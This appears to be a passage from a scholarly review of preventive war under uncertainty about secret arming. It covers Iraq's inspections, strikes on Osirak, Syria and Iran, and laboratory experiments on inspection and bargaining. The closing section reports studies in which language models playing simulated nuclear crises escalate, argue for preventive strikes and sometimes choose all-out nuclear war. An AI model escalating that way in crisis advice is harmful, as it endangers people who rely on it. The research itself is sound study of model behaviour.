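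2. **The deterrer must not want to exploit what the inspectors see.** Peace from the next period onwards is worth 9 to the two sides together. This has to cover what the deterrer could get by attacking the opened target, and what the target could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming, which is 0.9 × (0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 2) − 0.1 = 3.05. The deal fails if an attack on the opened target would be worth more than about 6.6 to the deterrer.

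If inspections raised the value of an attack to the deterrer from 6 to 7, for instance by revealing where the target's leaders sleep, no deal would be possible even if inspectors were certain to catch any attempt to arm. If inspections raised that value only to 6.5 and lowered the target's prospects in a war from 2 to 1.5, a deal could still be possible. But the deterrer would demand a larger share, leaving less to reward the target, so the required detection probability would rise to 0.67.

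Coe and Vaynman prove that when monitoring reveals nothing useful to an attacker, some level of monitoring always supports a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. So on their account, hidden arming leads to war only because the deterrer cannot credibly promise not to take advantage of a target that has opened itself to monitoring. Lake thought Debs and Monteiro had turned a commitment problem into an information problem, and Coe and Vaynman trace that information problem back to a commitment problem, this time the deterrer's.

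The trade-off is usually mild for large, slow civilian plants such as reactors, but severe for small activities that the military could carry out at many bases, especially in a secretive state. In Iraq, the security services had been involved in the biological programme from its beginning and had carried out much of the secret destruction in 1991. A convincing account of the programme or the destruction would have exposed the people who protected Saddam. After Kamil's defection, the inspectors began to investigate how Iraq hid things, and asked to visit more military sites and palaces. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to organise Saddam's overthrow. The fear of spying was well founded. US officials acknowledged in January 1999 that they had collected intelligence through the inspections.

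This explains the confrontations of 1996 to 1998 well, but less of what happened later. Early in 2002 Iraqi officials considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. Braut-Hegghammer read their correspondence and found that the officials raised security objections only about missiles. They also worried about exposing former suppliers and breaching nonproliferation treaties.

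### Iran and the expectation of air strikes

Another common explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, quotes the record of an interview in which Saddam, by then a prisoner, told the FBI agent George Piro that Iran was the main reason he had kept inspectors out. He said he had been more afraid of Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than of American retaliation.

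*Sanctions with Inspectors*, however, finds no new evidence of such a bluff. The Survey Group named Iran as Saddam's main reason for wanting weapons again, which is separate from his reason for obstructing inspectors. Debs and Monteiro accept that he may have had several audiences in mind, but point out that this had been true for more than a decade before the invasion. His remark to Piro can also be explained without a bluff about banned weapons, since a ruler may simply want to hide a weak army from a neighbour. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would then apply, with Iran as the country that might exploit what the inspectors saw.

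Schram argues that Saddam was willing to keep the inspectors out after his defeat in 1991 because he expected air strikes at worst. In Schram's model, a state trying to deter arming can respond with limited strikes instead of war, and the target does not know exactly how good that state is at them. Under these conditions, better strike forces can make war more likely.

In one of Schram's examples, there is a one-in-five chance that the deterrer is relatively poor at limited strikes. The target can arm cautiously, which never leads to war, or boldly, which leads to war if the deterrer is the poor striker. At first, cautious arming is worth about 0.40 to the target on average and bold arming 0.36, so the target arms cautiously. The deterrer then visibly improves its forces. Strikes now do so much damage that cautious arming is worth only 0.17. Bold arming is worth 0.24, because a deterrer that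 is very good at strikes will tolerate a much larger programme before going to war. The target therefore arms boldly, and the chance of war rises from zero to 20 per cent.

Schram treats shutting out inspectors as Iraq's version of arming, since it protected military secrets that would help in a future war. The four days of bombing in December 1998 showed the likely punishment. Saddam told Piro that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike. One of Saddam's advisers predicted in a recorded conversation that the Americans would use aircraft rather than troops because of their experience in Somalia. This account is persuasive for 1998 to 2002, but it cannot explain the final months before the war, because Iraq had let the inspectors back in by then.

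Saddam may also have seen little need to prove he was unarmed if he assumed the United States already knew. According to Vindy Archives' *The CIA misread Saddam*, a press report, he misjudged American intentions partly because he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was.

### Cooperation that came too late

By late 2002 Iraqi officials had orders to let the inspectors in even without an Iraqi minder. Senior officials spent hours pleading with their staff to obey. Braut-Hegghammer found that some people had hidden valuable documents, such as centrifuge designs, in their gardens. Some hoped to profit from them, and others were waiting for the regime to fall.

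Iraq's attempts to avoid trouble also raised suspicion. Officials told staff not to mention nerve gas in any message. Iraq had none, but outsiders took such precautions as a sign that it was cleaning up sites and hiding evidence. In its declaration to the UN, Iraq left out some historical details that it had previously disclosed, because it feared that Washington would use them to justify an invasion. Critics then accused it of withholding information. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the target is a single decision-maker, and clear evidence that it is arming is never wrong. The Iraqi government, however, kept producing false signs of guilt, partly through people it did not control.

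In early 2003 Amir al-Saadi, Saddam's science adviser, suggested several ways to resolve the remaining doubts about the weapons Iraq had destroyed in 1991. Blix thought these could have worked within months, perhaps weeks, though some gaps in the accounts would always remain. The Iraqis had little hope, and in February one official told Blix that the war was coming whatever either of them did.

### Whether better information would have prevented the war

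The best-supported explanation for Iraq's behaviour is that it feared confession would bring more punishment and no relief. This fear appears in private discussions over several years, and it explains why Iraq disclosed much more after Kamil had revealed its secrets. The fear of spying and a coup is also well supported, especially for the late 1990s. The evidence that Iraq was bluffing Iran is much weaker and depends heavily on what Saddam said as a prisoner.

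More satellites and spies would therefore have solved only part of the problem. They might have made Washington more confident that Iraq had no nuclear programme, as the inspectors' evidence already suggested by March 2003. But they could not have recovered the records Iraq destroyed in 1991 or measured the chemicals it had poured into the ground.

Iraq could have supplied more information itself, but it would have needed a believable promise that disclosure would end the sanctions and leave its government in place. Washington offered no such promise. *Sanctions with Inspectors* quotes the journalist Steve Coll, who calls American diplomacy before the war "a test designed for Saddam to fail". In March 2003 Bush said privately that US troops would enter Iraq even if Saddam left the country. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a deterrer has no reason to attack a target that it knows to be unarmed.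 Saddam did not believe that the United States would hold back even if it knew Iraq was unarmed, and he may have been right.

Even with perfect information about Iraq in 2003, the United States would have found a government that hoped to rearm once sanctions ended. To feel safe, the United States would have needed inspectors to stay for years, and Saddam would have had to admit them while it was still trying to remove him.

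## Other attacks on suspected weapons programmes

Most attacks on suspected weapons programmes have been air raids on one or a few sites, and most of the research on them concerns nuclear programmes. Iraq in 2003 is unusual because the attacker invaded the whole country and the programme did not exist. In the other cases there was nearly always a real plant to bomb, but the attackers were unsure how far the work had got, what it was for, or where the rest of it was.

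### The record since 1941

States have attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Most of these attacks took place during wars. The Allies bombed and sabotaged a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. In the 1980s Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr, as part of a wider campaign against Iran's economy. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes, both by Israel, on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007. It evidently treats the American strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 as a continuation of the Gulf War.

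Many other planned attacks were never carried out. In 1967 Egypt planned to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help with an attack on a South African plant but did not get it. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute.

The main statistical study is Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). They collected all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, then tested which features of the two states made this more likely. One of the strongest was a history of violent conflict between them, with a coefficient of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006. Fox and colleagues got the same numbers in 2020 when they reran the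 original code on the original data, but did not test whether the result holds under other methods of analysis.

In a logit model, the usual kind for yes-or-no outcomes, a coefficient of that size would mean that past conflict multiplies the odds by about 17, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to about 120. The data therefore support the direction of the effect well but leave its size very uncertain, as one would expect with so few events.

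Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that states are much more likely to consider attacking authoritarian countries than democracies. In the working-paper version (2009), they challenged the view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds attackers back. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with some individual cases. Fuhrmann himself writes that the United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences, and that India did not attack Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation. One possible explanation is that such consequences affect whether a state carries out an attack more than whether it considers one.

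In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war against it. Both countries attacked Iran in June 2025. This is only weak evidence against Fuhrmann and Kreps's theory, since they never ruled out a raid, and Israel and Iran had already fired on each other directly in 2024.

### How far off the estimates were

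American officials badly misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb, which it first tested in 1949. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, US intelligence agencies thought 1953 the most probable date; Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, said it would take 20 years; and President Harry Truman thought the Soviets would never match the American achievement.

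The historian Vince Houghton blames the way Washington organised its spying. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton argues that the effort against Nazi Germany succeeded because Groves controlled all of it, while the later effort against the Soviet Union had no such central control. If Houghton is right, the detection probability depends on the deterrer's bureaucracy as well as on the target's secrecy. But the Allies could also search German laboratories as their armies overran the country at the end of the war, which nobody could do in the Soviet Union.

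Washington knew about China's nuclear programme before the first test in 1964, and President John F. Kennedy seriously considered using force to stop it. Fuhrmann reports that the options included tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland. Kennedy worried that China's form of government and ideological fervour would make it more aggressive once it had a bomb, which is uncertainty about a rival's type. Since nobody doubted that China was arming, the choice depended mainly on whether a war would be worse than living with a Chinese bomb. This resembles the case in Debs and Monteiro's model in which the target arms openly.

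*Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper that became a 2014 article by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, compares US estimates of foreign nuclear programmes over several decades. It describes US agencies overestimating the progress of some countries and underestimating that of others. In a talk reported in Koch's *Weapons grade*, Montgomery put more weight on the overestimates. On that view, the overestimate of Iraq's weapons fits a decades-long pattern of exaggerating nuclear threats.

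Even if the errors balanced out overall, they would not balance out among the programmes that governments attack. Suppose ten programmes are each four years from a bomb, and an agency estimates two years for five of them and six years for the rest. Its average estimate is right, but a government that attacks whenever the estimate falls below three years will attack only the five programmes whose progress the agency has overestimated.

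### Osirak, a reactor in plain sight

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor openly from France. Its location was public knowledge, French technicians worked there every day, and the IAEA inspected it. Yet experts disagreed about how much plutonium it could make. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* gives estimates of 1 kg a year from the CIA, 2 kg from the Iraqis, 4 kg from the French and 8 kg from the Israelis. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kg, which would have taken Iraq five years to produce by the CIA's estimate and less than eight months by the Israelis'.

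The reactor's purpose was also in dispute. In 1975 Saddam Hussein publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Reiter doubts that Iraq could have used the reactor to make a weapon without getting caught. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used more fuel than research did, so France, the supplier, would have noticed and could have stopped deliveries.

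Israeli jets destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had started up. That September, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, to work on a secret weapons programme. By Reiter's figures, the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which Iraq had renounced nuclear weapons, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq learned to enrich uranium elsewhere.

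*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) concludes from new Iraqi sources that the raid set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but Iraq was still on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. Reiter thinks that Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb in 1979, so the two accounts differ on whether Israel attacked a weapons programme. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the raid comes close to being a mistaken preventive war, even though the reactor was real.

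Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when the United States attacked it in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best, argues that losing the reactor pushed Iraq into enriching uranium, which raised problems it could not solve in time. Reiter answers that Iraq had also not worked out how to build the explosive parts of a bomb, which it would have needed whether it used plutonium or enriched uranium.

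The raid may plausibly have sped up Iraq's secret work, but this is hard to prove. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s and had other reasons to want a bomb. Some of the evidence comes from former Iraqi scientists who accuse one another of exaggerating. It is much clearer that the programme became harder to detect. In 1991 American bombers missed some nuclear sites because the United States did not know they existed.

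Debs and Monteiro's model omits this effect because it assumes the probability of detection stays the same after an attack. If an attack drives the programme underground, that probability falls, and in the model a lower probability leads to more wars and a larger share of mistaken ones. An attack on a real programme may therefore make a later attack on an innocent target more likely.

### Syria and the timing of attacks

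Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help when Israel bombed it in September 2007. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. According to Fuhrmann, Bush thought that the bombing would be easy but that attacking a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would create "severe blowback". After the raid, Syria bulldozed what was left, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more. A reactor's plutonium has to be extracted in a separate plant before it can be used in a bomb, and the raid did not show whether Syria had plans for such a plant.

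Few governments condemned the raid, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. Braut-Hegghammer offers a possible reason in International Security's 2011 policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. A country with little nuclear industry may find rebuilding too expensive, while one that has mastered the whole process of making nuclear fuel can recover quickly and may want a bomb more than before. She expected an attack on Iran to have that effect. She presents this as a hypothesis, and it has had little testing because she counts only three earlier attacks aimed specifically at a nuclear programme. A broader 2011 review by Kreps and Fuhrmann, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summarises, found that such strikes were more useful than critics say but less useful than supporters claim, and that they worked better in peacetime than in wartime.

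The timing of the two Israeli raids fits poorly with Bas and Coe's 2016 model, in which the deterrer waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. Neither Iraq nor Syria was close to a bomb. But a cross-national study published by the Rising Powers Initiative found that a state's risk of attack rises as it gets closer to nuclear weapons and falls sharply once it has them. That study covers armed conflict in general, not just raids on nuclear sites.

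Israel may have been working to a different deadline, the start-up of each reactor. Bombing a running reactor can spread radioactive material, so both raids came near the last moment at which an attack was relatively safe. The model could allow for this if the deterrer watched for the end of that safer period instead of the completion of a bomb.

### Iran before the strikes of June 2025

Nobody doubted in 2025 that Iran had a large uranium enrichment programme. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a report to its Board of Governors, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent by mid-June 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has made uranium of that grade. *The Algemeiner*'s *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* calls it "a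 short step" from the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons.

In February 2021 Iran shut inspectors out of the workshops that make centrifuges and stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors broader access to sites and information. The IAEA therefore could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared nuclear work. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and on the same day Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit the plant but cancelled when Israel attacked on 13 June.

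PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that Iran has long said its nuclear programme is peaceful, while the IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. On the day of the attack, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had taken steps towards a weapon and could have one within a year, perhaps within months. In March, however, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that American agencies did not believe Iran was building one. The IAEA's findings do not settle which assessment was right, because being unable to rule out that Iran diverted uranium does not show that it did.

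### What the strikes made harder to see

Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States hit three nuclear sites on 22 June. President Donald Trump said that the American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment facilities. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to inspectors, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But inspectors have not been able to check the uranium since, and the damage to the plants does not establish what happened to it.

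| What inspectors could check | Early June 2025 | 27 February 2026 | 4 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | Almost all of it | None for over eight months | None for nearly a year |
| Declared enrichment plants | Three, with a fourth declared on 12 June | None | None |
| The 13 facilities that the June 2025 attacks missed | Routine inspections | 12 visited at least once since the attacks | Only the Bushehr power station since the new war began |
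| Centrifuge workshops | None since February 2021 | None | None |

If a country diverts enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, the IAEA aims to detect it within one month. By November 2026 the agency had gone 17 months without checking Iran's stock.

Part of this loss came from Iranian decisions. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025, then agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections would resume. In November the IAEA Board passed a resolution urging Iran to account for its uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement in response (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In February 2026 Iran wrote that normal inspections were inconsistent with its security while threats against it continued. The IAEA replied that a legal duty to cooperate could not depend on whether perceived threats were removed.

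Iran's letter fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that a target may refuse inspections because they could help an attacker. But a government hiding uranium could have written the same letter, so the refusal does little to show Iran's motive.

### The war that began in February 2026

On 27 February 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Satellite images also showed activity at the bombed enrichment sites of Natanz and Fordow, but without access the agency could not tell what it was for. In the model's terms, this was an ambiguous signal. American and Iranian negotiators had met the day before and had planned technical talks for the following week. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February.

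The stated aim of the attacks on Iran was to prevent it from getting a bomb, The Algemeiner reports. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), its first report after the war began, describes damage visible from satellites. The attacks had damaged entrance buildings at Natanz, severely damaged a heavy-water plant at Khondab, and hit a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. The agency still did not know how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was.

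By June a ceasefire was in place, and Denmark's *IAEA Board of Governors* (2026) urged both sides to keep it until they could reach a durable agreement. Trump insisted that Iran give up its enriched uranium, but negotiators had turned to a preliminary deal that would postpone nuclear questions, according to The Express Tribune (2026). In September Iran said the war had blocked the routes to its sites, Radio Farda reported. In November, inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*, the IAEA did not know exactly where Iran's fourth enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in the Isfahan tunnels.

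Iran had the uranium in June 2025, the attacks that month wrecked its known enrichment plants, and inspectors then lost track of the material. Nobody outside Iran has shown publicly whether Iran was working on a weapon before either attack, or whether it had resumed enrichment by February 2026. It is therefore too early to say whether the second attack was against a real programme or was based on a mistake. The eight-month interval suggests that the attackers did not expect the effects of the first campaign to last long.

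The attackers could also see more than the IAEA's loss of access suggests. They had their own spies and satellites, and may have known things they could not share with the inspectors. But other governments now have less independent evidence for checking Israeli or American claims.

The episodes differ in what the deterrer was unsure about.

| Episode | Was there a programme? | Main uncertainty | Response |
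|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1940s | Yes | When it would succeed | No attack |
| China, early 1960s | Yes | How China would behave with a bomb | No attack |
| Iraq, 1981 | A reactor, but scholars dispute whether there was a weapons programme | What the reactor was for | Air raid |
| Syria, 2007 | A reactor | Whether it was part of a larger weapons effort | Air raid |
| Iraq, 2003 | No | Whether a programme existed | Invasion |
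| Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment, but the weapons claim is in dispute | What Iran intended, and whether it had undeclared sites | Air campaign |
| Iran, February 2026 | Unknown | Where the uranium was, and whether enrichment had resumed | War |

### Programmes that leave no trace

A list of attacks and known programmes cannot include the programmes that governments never started because they feared an attack. In the earlier two-period example, a deterrer with a detection probability of 0.9 faces no arming and never attacks. At 0.5, a hundred confrontations produce 40 programmes and 80 wars. A researcher who collected only programmes and wars would find many cases from the second situation and none from the first, and might conclude that threats of attack rarely work.

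Secret programmes that nobody discovered are also missing from the record, which makes intelligence agencies look better at finding them than they are. Iraq's work in the 1980s nearly went undiscovered. Inspectors visited throughout the decade without finding it, and learned how far it had got only after Iraq lost the 1991 war.

Fuhrmann and Kreps reduce the problem by including attacks that governments considered but did not carry out. But they can include only the plans that became known, which probably overrepresents countries where archives open and former officials write memoirs. Their data also cannot show how many governments gave up the idea of a bomb before anyone thought of attacking them.

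Mistaken attacks are especially hard to count. Because an occupying army controlled Iraq, investigators could establish that the country had no programme in 2003. An air raid gives the attacker no such access, and the target may clear the site, as Syria did. Iraq may therefore be the best-known mistaken preventive war partly because it is one of the few cases anyone could check.

Levy points out that most case studies of preventive war concentrate on the attacker and neglect what the rising state thought, including whether it feared an attack. The records of governments that considered building a bomb and decided against it would help fill that gap. They would still be hard to interpret, because a government may give up a programme because of its cost, pressure from an ally or a change of leader, as well as fear of an air raid.

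## Experiments with human players and language models

Unlike a historian, an experimenter sees every choice and can change one condition at a time. Experiments with students playing for small sums can show whether people respond to incentives as the models assume, though not how governments decide on war.

### Inspection games and harsher penalties

In laboratory versions of the inspection game, one player decides whether to break a rule while the other decides whether to pay for an inspection. As in Debs and Monteiro's model, both players have to be unpredictable.

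Suppose a worker who shirks gains 10 if unnoticed and loses 10 if the employer checks. The employer gains 15 by catching a shirker and loses 5 on a wasted check. In theory, the worker shirks a quarter of the time and the employer checks half the time, because at those rates neither can gain by changing. If the worker's penalty rises to 30, the employer checks only a quarter of the time, and the worker still shirks a quarter of the time.

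*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) tested this prediction in an experiment. The prediction could explain why many field studies had failed to find that tougher penalties reduce crime. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) bases the conclusion in its title on two laboratory experiments. On this account, people break the rule less often when the penalty is harsher, whereas perfectly strategic players would expect fewer inspections and break it as often as before. So people do not mix their choices quite as the theory predicts, because they give too much weight to their own payoffs and too little to how the other side will adjust.

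*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for workers who shirked with bonuses for workers who did not. Theory predicts that fines reduce shirking in their game and that bonuses increase it. This makes sense if the employer keeps the fines and pays the bonuses, because the employer then gains more from catching a shirker and pays more when a check finds someone working. Fines did reduce shirking. According to *Bankers, beware*, a briefing on the experiment, bonuses did not make people work harder, and employers and workers together earned 19 per cent more with fines than with bonuses. But workers also dislike fines for their own sake, so the result does not show that they were anticipating the employer's checks.

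In a related experiment, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues let employers reward or punish workers after seeing how each round had turned out. Rewards and punishments reduced shirking equally well when employers could use them only after an inspection, but rewards worked better when no inspection was required. This gives some support to paying a target to stay unarmed. However, an employer soon sees what a worker has produced, while a deterrer may see nothing until the weapons are ready.

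If governments behave like Rauhut and Junker's players, making a programme more expensive would reduce arming even where Debs and Monteiro's model predicts no change.

### Bargaining with a rival that is growing stronger

Other experiments test the commitment problem. Both players know exactly how power will shift, so nobody has to guess whether the other is arming.

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) had 72 students play a version of Fearon's game. One player offered the other a share of a pie. If the other refused, the two fought. Each lost a fifth of one pie, and a lottery decided who got the whole pie from then on. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery rose from 30 to 70 per cent after the first period. Each period, the game had a 30 per cent chance of continuing in some sessions and a 70 per cent chance in others.

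In theory, an offer of 73 per cent of the first pie would keep the peace at the lower probability, but no offer would be enough at the higher one, because the weaker future position mattered more. Once the students had some experience, they rejected 51 per cent of first offers at the lower probability and 63 per cent at the higher. That difference could be chance (p = 0.08), but it was larger and clearer when Tingley excluded the few offers below half the pie, with rejection rates of 45 and 61 per cent. Many proposers also offered too little. At the lower probability, even experienced proposers offered 63 per cent on average, below the 73 per cent needed, which may explain some of the fighting where theory predicted none.

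*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports a larger experiment, with 470 students. In each of two stages, a rising player offered a declining player part of a 10-token pie. If the declining player fought, the winner took 20 tokens and each side lost 5. The declining player's chance of winning fell from 80 per cent in the first stage to 30 per cent in the second. Fighting in the first stage therefore earned the declining player 11 tokens on average, while the rising player could offer at most 10 in that stage, and any promise about the second stage was in theory worthless.

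| Condition | Prediction | Share of first offers that led to a fight |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | War | 57% |
| Declining player's first-stage chance of winning is 70% instead of 80% | Peace | 41% |
| Rising player can make a binding second-stage offer | Peace | 44% |
| Players exchange messages for two minutes before each round | War | 29% |
| Same two players, in the same roles, for all 20 rounds | War | 37% |
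| Fighting costs each side 9 tokens | Peace | 27% |
| Fighting costs each side 1 token | War | 72% |

A smaller shift in power, binding offers and a higher cost of war all reduced fighting, as theory predicts. But the differences were much smaller than in the theory, which predicts a jump from certain peace to certain war. Powell's condition therefore seems more useful for telling when war becomes more likely than for telling whether it will happen.

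Binding offers helped less than they could have because rising players often promised too little. In 42 per cent of cases they promised less than the 11 tokens needed, and 60 per cent of those offers led to a fight, compared with 32 per cent of offers that promised enough.

The effect of conversation is harder to explain, because it halved the rate of fighting even though theory gives it no role. Abbink and colleagues found that many pairs agreed on one of two ways to divide the 20 tokens equally, either 10 and then nothing, or 5 in each stage. They found no sign that declining players had come to trust promises about the second stage. A first offer of 5 led to a fight 66 per cent of the time in the baseline, but only 31 per cent when the players could talk. An equal split of tokens is easy to recognise as fair, but two governments may not agree on what an equal split would be.

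### Attacks that bring no gain

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the deterrer attacks to avoid a loss it can calculate. People may also attack when they have nothing to gain, only because the other side could hurt them.

Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, let two players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, either player could strike the other, wiping out the victim's earnings, severely cutting their later income and removing their ability to strike back. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, report that up to 80 per cent of players struck, even though doing so brought no material benefit. Abbink and de Haan used four versions of the game to separate spite from the fear of spite. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and much less hostility where the players trusted each other.

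*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) likewise found that many participants attacked someone who could attack them, although neither side had an incentive to attack. Whether the other person belonged to the same arbitrary group made no difference. A later experiment with 176 people, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), again found that people attacked out of fear, not spite. In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic describes these players as paying to protect what they had left, even though they would have earned more by staying passive.

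In Levy's terms, these attacks are closer to pre-emptive than to preventive war, because the players feared an attack that could come at any moment. They still matter for the theory of secret arming, because a deterrer that is more afraid than its possible losses justify will attack on less suspicion than the model predicts, and so will hit innocent targets more often.

### When players cannot see each other's weapons

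*Arms Races and Conflict* comes closest to testing secret arming. Abbink and colleagues added weapons to the first-strike game. In each of 12 rounds, a player could spend 1 Australian dollar on a weapon that worked from the next round on. A strike cost 1.50 dollars and succeeded only if the attacker had more weapons. An attacker with fewer weapons destroyed itself, and both players lost if they had the same number.

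In some pairs, the players could see each other's stock of weapons, and in others they could not. Players struck in 13 of the 29 pairs with visible weapons but in only 3 of the 29 with hidden ones. One of those three strikes was a slip, as the player later admitted, and the other two destroyed both sides. One player pulled ahead at some point in 17 of the visible pairs, and in 13 of these the stronger player struck. One player also pulled ahead in 16 of the hidden pairs, but neither player could see this, and nobody struck in those pairs. Players spent an average of $7.60 each when the weapons were hidden and $7.22 when they were visible, so hiding the weapons did not make players buy fewer.

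Secrecy therefore kept the peace in this game, while in Debs and Monteiro's model it leads to war. The results differ mainly because a mistaken attack was more dangerous in the game. Attacking a rival that had secretly armed was often suicidal, so players who were unsure held back. In the model, the target's new weapons do not work yet, so the deterrer wins the same war whether or not the target has started arming. The experiment is therefore more relevant to rivals with finished arsenals than to an unfinished programme. The players also had no material reason to arm or attack.

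In another version of the game, one player started with half a weapon more than the other, and both could see this. Players struck in 21 of these 30 pairs. In nine pairs, the stronger player struck in the first round, before it could see whether its rival was buying a weapon. The stronger player could have waited safely and cheaply by buying one weapon for a dollar, watching what its rival did, and striking later only if necessary.

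In eight other pairs the stronger player struck later, and in three of these the rival had bought no weapons. The attackers in those three pairs could see this, so better detection would not have stopped them. Letting unequal players also bargain over 7 dollars in every round made strikes less common, and they occurred in only 7 of 26 pairs.

### Language models in simulated crises

Language models can play long crisis games cheaply and write out reasons for their choices. But they were trained on a great deal of writing about nuclear strategy, and a scenario's wording can suggest the answer.

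*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier wargames in which five models played eight countries over 14 simulated days. All the models tended to get into arms races. They also escalated at first in every scenario, including one that began without an invasion or a cyberattack. In other tests the paper describes, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

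Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides received numerical estimates of the rival's forces and simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The main uncertainty was therefore about what the rival would do, and much less about how strong it was.

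In every game where one model led a rising power and the other a declining one, Payne found arguments for acting before the balance shifted. This is weak evidence that the models worked out the logic of preventive war for themselves, since the briefing had already described one side as declining. Claude also argued for immediate action when it led the rising power, citing an instruction that "this opportunity may not come again". In Fearon's and Powell's models, a rising power does better to wait.

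Another scenario, which comes closer to an attack on suspicion, warns that the rival is preparing a massive nuclear strike and that whoever strikes first will probably survive. In one game, Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. In another, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, one step below all-out war, and the simulation's random accidents turned it into a full attack. Claude, playing against Gemini, reasoned that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and de-escalated. Each of these results comes from a single game. The briefing also gave the models little reason to doubt the threat, since it described the intelligence as highly reliable and said that hesitation meant destruction.

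GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It typically went no further than deploying tactical nuclear weapons in open-ended games, but went as far as threatening cities or preparing a full strike when time was limited. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of time. Still, a preventive attacker is by definition running out of time, so a model that seems restrained in an open-ended test might not be in that position. Payne expects newer models to replace these three quickly and perhaps to behave differently.

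### The combination these experiments leave out

None of these experiments combines secret arming, a delay before the weapons work, and a deterrer that can gain from attacking during the delay. So no player had to decide whether to attack after an ambiguous signal. The experiments also do not test the prediction that better detection reduces the share of attacks that are mistaken.

An experimenter could turn the earlier two-period example into a game and test whether targets arm more often as detection improves. With detection probabilities of 50 and 80 per cent, about 75 independent confrontations at each level would usually be enough to detect the predicted rise in arming from 40 to 63 per cent.

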